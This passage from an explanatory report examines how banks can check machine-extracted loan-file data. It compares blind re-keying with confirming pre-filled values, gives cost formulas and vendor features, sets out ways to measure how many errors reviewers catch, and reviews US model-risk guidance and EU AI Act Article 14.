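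Under the confidence rule, the examiner rates her confidence in each judgement before she sees the suspect's print. She can revise an uncertain judgement fairly freely. If she wants to change one she was sure of, another examiner may have to review it blind, or the laboratory may not allow the change. The letter proposes this rule but doesn't test whether it reduces errors.

A bank could adapt this by adding an "unsure" key to answer-first review. If the reviewer was unsure of her entry, she sees the machine's value and decides. If she was sure, the field goes to someone who hasn't seen either entry. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answer. When it differed from their own, they adopted it 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident and 35.9% if they had been most confident. Reviewers might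 likewise give up some entries they were sure of, and the blind check would protect the correct ones.

### When blind entry pays

Suppose a share e of the machine's values is wrong, and each wrong value that nobody catches costs the bank L on average. Out of N fields, e × N are wrong. Blind entry catches e × N × (d(blind) − d(confirm)) more of them than confirmation does, where d is the detection rate, and each extra catch saves L. The extra labour costs N × w, where w is the extra cost per field. N cancels out, so blind entry pays when

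e × (d(blind) − d(confirm)) × L > w.

At $36 an hour, a second of staff time costs one cent, so the three extra seconds blind entry takes per value cost $0.03. If 1% of values are wrong, and blind entry detects 88% of errors while confirmation detects 60%, blind entry saves money when 0.01 × 0.28 × L is more than $0.03, where L is the loss from a missed error. L must then be more than about $11. If only 0.1% of values are wrong, L must be more than about $107.

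The two detection rates come from Kawado and colleagues, whose operators checked each other's typing at the kidney registry. The lower rate is for reading aloud, not for confirming values on a screen. Nobody appears to have measured either rate for people checking machine output on loan files, so a bank should replace both rates with its own figures.

The three extra seconds per field are also an assumption. Double entry at the registry took only about 0.6 seconds more per field than reading aloud, which would lower the first break-even loss to about $2. A reviewer who would otherwise accept a value without opening the document might need ten extra seconds, which would raise the break-even loss to about $36. If 1.2% of the fields produce a mismatch and each takes 30 seconds to adjudicate, the break-even loss rises from $11 to $12.

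The $107 figure holds only if reviewers still catch 60% of errors as errors become rarer. If they caught only 40%, while blind entry still caught 88%, the break-even loss would be $62.50. Better software therefore weakens the case for blind entry, but by less than the fall in errors alone would.

By the same rule, blind entry is easiest to justify for low-confidence fields. At the invented bank, two in five of the values that score below 0.90 are wrong, so typing them blind saves money if a missed error costs more than 27 cents. Only about one in 500 of the values that score 0.99 or more is wrong, so typing those blind saves money only if a missed error costs more than $53, as it does in some fields.

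### Three fields in the loan file

The table applies the rule to three fields, using invented losses. For monthly income, if one missed error in 20 changes the lending decision and a wrong decision costs $5,000, the average loss is $250 per missed error. A wrong passport number fails the identity check, and correcting it takes about $40 of staff time. A wrong address for the employer leads to a returned letter, which costs $2.

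| Field | Loss per missed error | Saving per blind entry, 1% of values wrong | Saving per blind entry, 0.1% of values wrong | Worth three cents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | $250 | 70 cents | 7 cents | Yes, at both error rates |
| Passport number | $40 | 11 cents | 1.1 cents | Only at 1% |
| Employer's address | $2 | 0.6 cents | 0.06 cents | No |

The result for income is not very sensitive to errors in the borrowed detection rates. Blind entry may help less with income than with a passport number, since a keyer who doesn't know the rule about bonuses will make the same mistake as the machine. But if 1% of incomes are wrong, blind entry's detection rate has to be only 1.2 percentage points higher than confirmation's for it to be worthwhile. If 0.1% are wrong, it has to be 12 points higher.

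For 1,000 files a day, blind entry of income alone would take 50 minutes and cost $30, while blind entry of all fifty fields would cost $1,500. The address is an even worse candidate for blind entry than it appears in the table, because a full address takes much longer than three seconds to type.

### What document-processing products offer

Several established products support blind second entry, and the first entry can come from a machine. IBM's *Verifying in multiple passes* describes two methods in Datacap, its document-capture software. In both, a recognition engine can make the first entry, and the operator who types the second can't see it.

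In IBM's two-pass method, Datacap accepts the operator's value if it matches the machine's hidden value. Otherwise she types it again, and Datacap accepts it only when she has entered the same value twice in a row. The method needs no adjudicator and never shows her the machine's value. But if the machine was right and she misreads a smudged digit the same way twice, Datacap accepts her error.

In the double-blind method, Datacap saves both entries and a third operator settles any differences. According to IBM's *Actions that support multi-pass verification*, the software can compare the entries beforehand and mark mismatches as problems. The third operator can pick either value or type a new one twice. She can see which entry came first, so she can identify the machine's entry if she knows it always comes first. IBM's *Settings that support multi-pass verification* describes how a bank can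 choose which value appears in the entry box and which ones appear beside it. The operator is probably more likely to accept the value in the box, as with any pre-filled value.

Tungsten Automation's *Blind double keying* is a setting for individual fields, so a bank can use it for income but not for the employer's address. The user types into an empty box and sees a message if the new value differs from the original. The bank decides whether the user then sees the original value. Tungsten recommends showing it only to advanced users who understand that they must type what is in the image, not try to match the earlier entry.

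Hyperscience, another document-processing company, offers a similar choice. Its *Transcription Supervision Consensus* describes a setting that requires at least one manual entry for a field, however confident the machine is, and repeats the task until two entries match. A bank could use it to catch errors that the machine makes with high confidence in critical fields. Both matching entries can come from the same keyer, so a mistake she makes twice can be accepted, as in IBM's two-pass method. A separate option makes her wait before trying again, which gives a colleague the chance to do it.

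For fields without this setting, Hyperscience normally uses the low-confidence design. Its *Transcription Settings* explains that values above a threshold go through automatically and the rest go to a keyer. By default, these fields are not pre-filled with the machine's best guess, so the keyer types them blind. To measure accuracy, Hyperscience also has people re-enter a random sample of fields, which starts at 10% and falls to 1% as records build up. According to *Scoring transcription accuracy*, the system gives up on a sampled field if three human entries produce no match.

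ABBYY's *Double verification* (2024) describes a mode in which two operators verify the same field and any mismatch goes to a further check. ABBYY's *Verification properties* (2024) calls the two checks independent, but the instructions for turning the mode on don't mention hiding the software's reading. A bank should therefore ask whether the software's reading is hidden from the operators, or only each operator's entry from the other.

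Other products pre-fill the values and direct reviewers to the less certain ones. LandingAI recommends passing fields above a confidence threshold straight to the next system and sending the rest to a review queue. Thomson Reuters' *Reviewing data in Verification* describes a tool for tax documents in which pressing Enter takes the reviewer to the next uncertain field. Reviewers can also check fields marked as certain, but they have to go to those themselves.

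## How can a bank tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

The choice between blind re-keying and confirming pre-filled values depends on what share of errors reviewers catch, which a bank can't learn from its ordinary records. The software logs every value that reviewers change, but a wrong value they accept looks the same in the database as a right one.

### Why a low correction rate proves little

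Suppose reviewers change 30 values in 10,000. The machine could be right 99.7% of the time, or it could make many more errors that reviewers miss. The table assumes that reviewers make no false corrections.

| Wrong values from the machine | Share that reviewers catch | Corrections | Wrong values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100% | 30 | 0 |
| 50 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 270 |

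The correction rate is the machine's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' detection rate, so a bank can't work out either one from the correction rate alone. If the correction rate drops from 0.9% to 0.3% after a software upgrade, the machine may be making fewer errors, or the reviewers may be catching fewer because they have started to trust it.

A bank has the same problem if it uses the reviewed values as an answer key for the machine. In the third row, the machine would score 99.7% when the true figure is 99%. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 people and warn that reviewing a model's labels can change which labels people choose and so distort the model's measured performance. Their tasks were subjective, with several plausible answers, so the effect should be smaller for figures on a payslip.

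Agreement between two reviewers doesn't show that they catch errors either, if both saw the same prefill. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 values are wrong, and each reviewer independently catches a share d of them. They disagree only where one catches an error and the other misses it, which happens on about 100 × 2 × d × (1 − d) values. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors disagree on about 48 values and agree on 99.5%. Two who each catch 10% disagree on about 18 and agree on 99.8%, so the worse pair looks more reliable.

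A bank could make better use of the two reviews by estimating the total number of errors with a method ecologists use to count animals. If each reviewer finds 60 errors and 45 of them are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 60 / 45 = 80, so each reviewer seems to catch 75%. But this assumes that all errors are equally hard to spot. If 50 errors have a 90% chance of being caught and another 50 have a 30% chance, each reviewer still finds 60 on average and they share 45, but the true total is 100 and the detection rate is 60%. The method undercounts errors that both reviewers tend to miss, such as a bonus counted as regular income.

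### Planting errors

A bank can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting wrong values in the data they check and counting how many they correct. The idea dates back to at least 1959, when A. J. McKeon wrote a conference paper, listed in Harris's references, on using "controlled errors" to estimate the true quality of a process. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and also make 30 genuine corrections, the machine probably made about 30 / 0.6 = 50 errors, and about 20 of them are still in the files.

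Planting errors shows how many real errors reviewers catch only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of misread figures and 31% of figures that broke a rule. If a quarter of a bank's real errors are misreadings and the rest break a rule, reviewers like these would catch about 44% of them, but a bank that planted only swapped digits would report 82%.

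The safest source of realistic test errors is the machine's own past mistakes. When a bank discovers a wrong value in a closed file, it can later give a different reviewer a copy of that file with the machine's original mistake restored, so nobody has to guess what a plausible error looks like. These files will still leave out any kind of error the bank has never discovered, so someone who knows the lender's definitions should add examples of those by hand.

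Planting errors in copies of closed files also keeps those errors out of lending decisions. The copies need recent dates, though, because a reviewer would recognize a two-year-old payslip in today's queue as a test. If a bank plants errors in live files instead, the software should hold each file until it has restored as many values as it altered.

The result needs a margin of error. For a detection rate d measured on n planted errors, the approximate 95% margin is

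1.96 × √(d × (1 − d) / n).

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error on their catch rate is about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and it falls to about 5 points if they catch 240 of 400. The invented bank could plant 400 errors in 20 working days by adding 20 a day, which would raise the daily number of wrong values only from 500 to 520. If it has 20 reviewers, each sees 20 planted errors, and someone who catches 12 could have a true catch rate between about 39% and 78%. A bank needs several months of results before it can fairly compare two reviewers, unless one catches almost nothing.

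A bank that wants to measure its reviewers' ordinary detection rate without raising it should plant few errors and withhold feedback, because frequent errors and feedback both change how people check. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, treat both as things managers can adjust. On a medical labelling platform, they kept the share of positive cases at 20% in ordinary work and varied it between 20% and 50% in the items that came with feedback.

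### Blind re-keying a sample after review

Planted errors measure how reviewers handle mistakes the bank already knows about. To find other mistakes, the bank can have someone else blindly re-key a random sample of fields that reviewers have finished. An adjudicator then settles any mismatch without knowing which entry came from the review.

Suppose reviewers corrected 30 wrong values in a sample of 10,000 fields, and blind re-keying then finds 20 more. If re-keying catches 88% of errors, as it did at the Japanese kidney registry, about 23 wrong values (20 / 0.88) remained after review. The machine therefore made about 53 errors, and the reviewers caught 30 of them, or about 57%.

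With so few errors, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 43% to 70%. The 88% is also probably too high here, because the registry's figure covers all of the first operator's errors, while the errors left after a review have already got past one person. If re-keying catches fewer of them, the estimate changes a good deal.

| Share of the remaining errors that re-keying catches | Wrong values left after review | Estimated detection rate of reviewers |
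|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 60% |
| 88% | 23 | 57% |
| 60% | 33 | 47% |
| 40% | 50 | 38% |

Apart from chance, the reviewers' true catch rate is at most 60% and could be far lower. To narrow that range, a bank can take a few hundred of the sampled fields where the entries matched, concentrating on fields such as income, and have a specialist who knows the definitions read the source documents for them.

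Re-keying also reveals false corrections. If the log shows that the reviewer changed the machine's 3,412.50 to 3,472.50, and the keyer types 3,412.50, the reviewer introduced the error. The bank should count such cases separately and remove them from both the 30 corrections and the 20 remaining errors before it estimates the detection rate.

Every field needs a chance of being sampled. Harris explains that sequential sampling could not give the National Center for Health Statistics an unbiased estimate of the error rate, because codes after the stopping point could never enter the sample. Errors were not spread evenly through a batch, so the agency had to draw records from the whole batch. Similarly, a bank that re-keys only the first 500 fields each morning would not find out how well reviewers catch errors when they are tired at the end of the afternoon.

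### How large a sample has to be

Errors that survive review are rare, so a small sample usually contains none. If 0.2% of reviewed values are wrong, the chance that n random fields include at least one error is 1 − 0.998^n. This chance reaches 95% at about 1,500 fields. The table assumes that re-keying catches every error.

| Fields re-keyed | Wrong values expected at a 0.2% error rate | Chance of finding none |
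|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1,500 | 3 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 20 | Almost zero |
| 50,000 | 100 | Almost zero |

An audit of 200 fields would therefore find no errors two times out of three, and a manager might take that as proof that the review works. If re-keying catches only 88% of errors, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires auditing about 1,700 fields instead of 1,500.

Finding one error shows only that some exist. Estimating their rate to within about 20% requires finding around 100 errors, which means re-keying 50,000 fields at this error rate. If the invented bank sampled 1% of each day's output, it would re-key 10,000 fields in 20 working days. At an assumed ten seconds a field, that is 83 minutes of work a day.

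Sampling whole files saves time because the keyer opens each document once for all its fields. But errors tend to cluster, as Goh and Mueller found in one of their data sets, so a bank learns less from 200 complete files than from 10,000 fields in 10,000 different files. It would need a larger sample of complete files for the same precision.

The sample corrects very little by itself. In the example, re-keying fixes 20 values, but about 2,250 of the other 990,000 fields from that month would still be wrong. Harris distinguishes process control, which shows when work has gone wrong but seldom leads anyone to correct it, from acceptance sampling, in which a bad sample sends the whole batch back. A bank could do something in between. If 12 of the 20 errors were in the income field, it could have someone re-key income in every file from that month.

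A bank can also compare the catch rates from planted errors and blind samples. If reviewers catch 85% of planted errors but the blind sample suggests they catch 50% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

### What review logs can add

Review software can also record how long a reviewer spent on each field, whether she opened the source document and how often she changed a value. These records cost almost nothing and cover every field, but they don't measure whether she noticed errors.

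Review logs are most useful for showing that a check did not happen. If a reviewer accepted net pay without opening the payslip, she can't have compared the two. The logs therefore put a rough upper limit on the share of errors reviewers caught. If reviewers opened the source for only 40% of fields, and errors are equally common in the rest, they can't have caught much more than 40% of the errors, apart from those that look wrong without the document. The logs can't show this if the screen opens the payslip automatically.

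Whether a reviewer opened the document and how long they spent on it are much weaker evidence. In the emissions experiment, Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy and the time spent on the task (r below 0.04, or less than 0.2% of the variation in accuracy). Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others. Excluding two unusually difficult tables, they were slightly less accurate on tables that took them longer, so a long pause may mean that the reviewer finds the value confusing.

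People who took longer did miss fewer errors once the researchers adjusted for other factors, but a bank would have little reason to expect better checking if it set a target of, say, 50 seconds a field.

Beck and colleagues propose looking for people who accept or reject every suggestion. Accepting everything was clearly a bad sign in their test, where four of the seven scored values were wrong, but it may be correct in a bank if few values are wrong. If 1% of values are wrong, a reviewer who catches every error has only a 5% chance of accepting 300 values in a row, so a run that long deserves a closer look. If 0.1% are wrong, the chance is 74%, and the same run is little evidence of a problem.

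Logs are best used to decide which reviewers to test further. A bank can send more planted errors to reviewers who rarely open the source and check whether they catch a smaller share than other reviewers do. If they don't, how often a reviewer opens the source is a poor measure of how well they catch errors.

### What US supervisors ask

Model risk is the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. American banks followed the Federal Reserve's 2011 supervisory guidance on it, a letter called SR 11-7, until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The current text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work and, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management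 Guidance for Banks* (2026), 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. The agencies say they won't criticise a bank for not following it, but they can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The guidance also leaves out most modern extraction software. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly, and this rules out a vision-language model that reads payslips. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for such tools. Older, non-generative recognition software could be in scope, but the guidance defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and it is debatable whether reading a number off a page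 counts.

Extracted data can still matter to supervisors as a model input. The guidance covers conventional statistical models that score an applicant's credit, and the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. They also say that testing includes a critical look at data quality. Blind re-keying of a sample of the income field would be a sensible way to check that quality, but the guidance contains no instruction to do it.

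### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, which include evaluating a person's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires human oversight of these systems, and the overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since people's attention still goes to marks on an image after researchers tell them to ignore the marks.

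Article 14 does not apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start date for this group of uses from 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system lawfully on the market before the new rules apply does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

It is less clear whether Article 14 will apply to software that only extracts data. A provider can exempt a system that performs a "narrow procedural task", and the Act's introduction gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is what extraction software does. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limits the exemption by treating several AI components as one system when together they materially influence a decision about a person, even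 if some of them would be exempt on their own. An exempt component must be separable and must not feed into outputs that materially influence the case.

In the loan file, the extracted income goes directly into the calculation used to decide whether the applicant can borrow. If an AI credit score uses that figure, the extraction software could well count as part of a high-risk system. If a person or a simple fixed formula makes the decision, there may be no AI credit scoring for the software to be part of. The table applies the draft guidelines to five cases, and its entries for extraction software are an interpretation.

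| Use of AI | Would Article 14 apply from 2 December 2027? |
|---|---|
| Scoring a person's mortgage application | Yes |
| Extracting income that feeds such a score | Probably, because the parts work as one system |
| Turning scans into text for an archive | No, if the provider uses the exemption |
| Extracting accounts only for loans to companies | No, because the rule covers credit for people |
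| Reading passports only for money-laundering checks | No, unless the system also helps to assess credit |

A bank can't avoid the high-risk label by adding a reviewer. The Commission states that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and treats oversight as a duty that comes with the label. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database.

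Under the Commission's draft, systems that attach a score or ranking to input data don't qualify for the exemption, because scores and rankings influence the human assessment. This probably means scores for how useful or credible a document is. A confidence score instead rates the machine's own reading, and the draft doesn't address this difference.

These guidelines are not binding, and Jones Day expected a final version before the high-risk duties apply (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission could therefore still change how it treats extraction.

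### Does any rule prescribe a review protocol?

Neither the US guidance nor Article 14 specifies whether a lender's reviewers should see the machine's value, what share of errors they must catch or how to measure that share. OCBC's duty in Singapore to have analysts confirm or correct every value is more specific, but a reviewer could meet it without catching any errors.

Article 14 does set a protocol for one use of AI, the remote identification of people by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Each of them starts from the match the machine proposed, so in the statistical agencies' terms this is dependent verification done twice.
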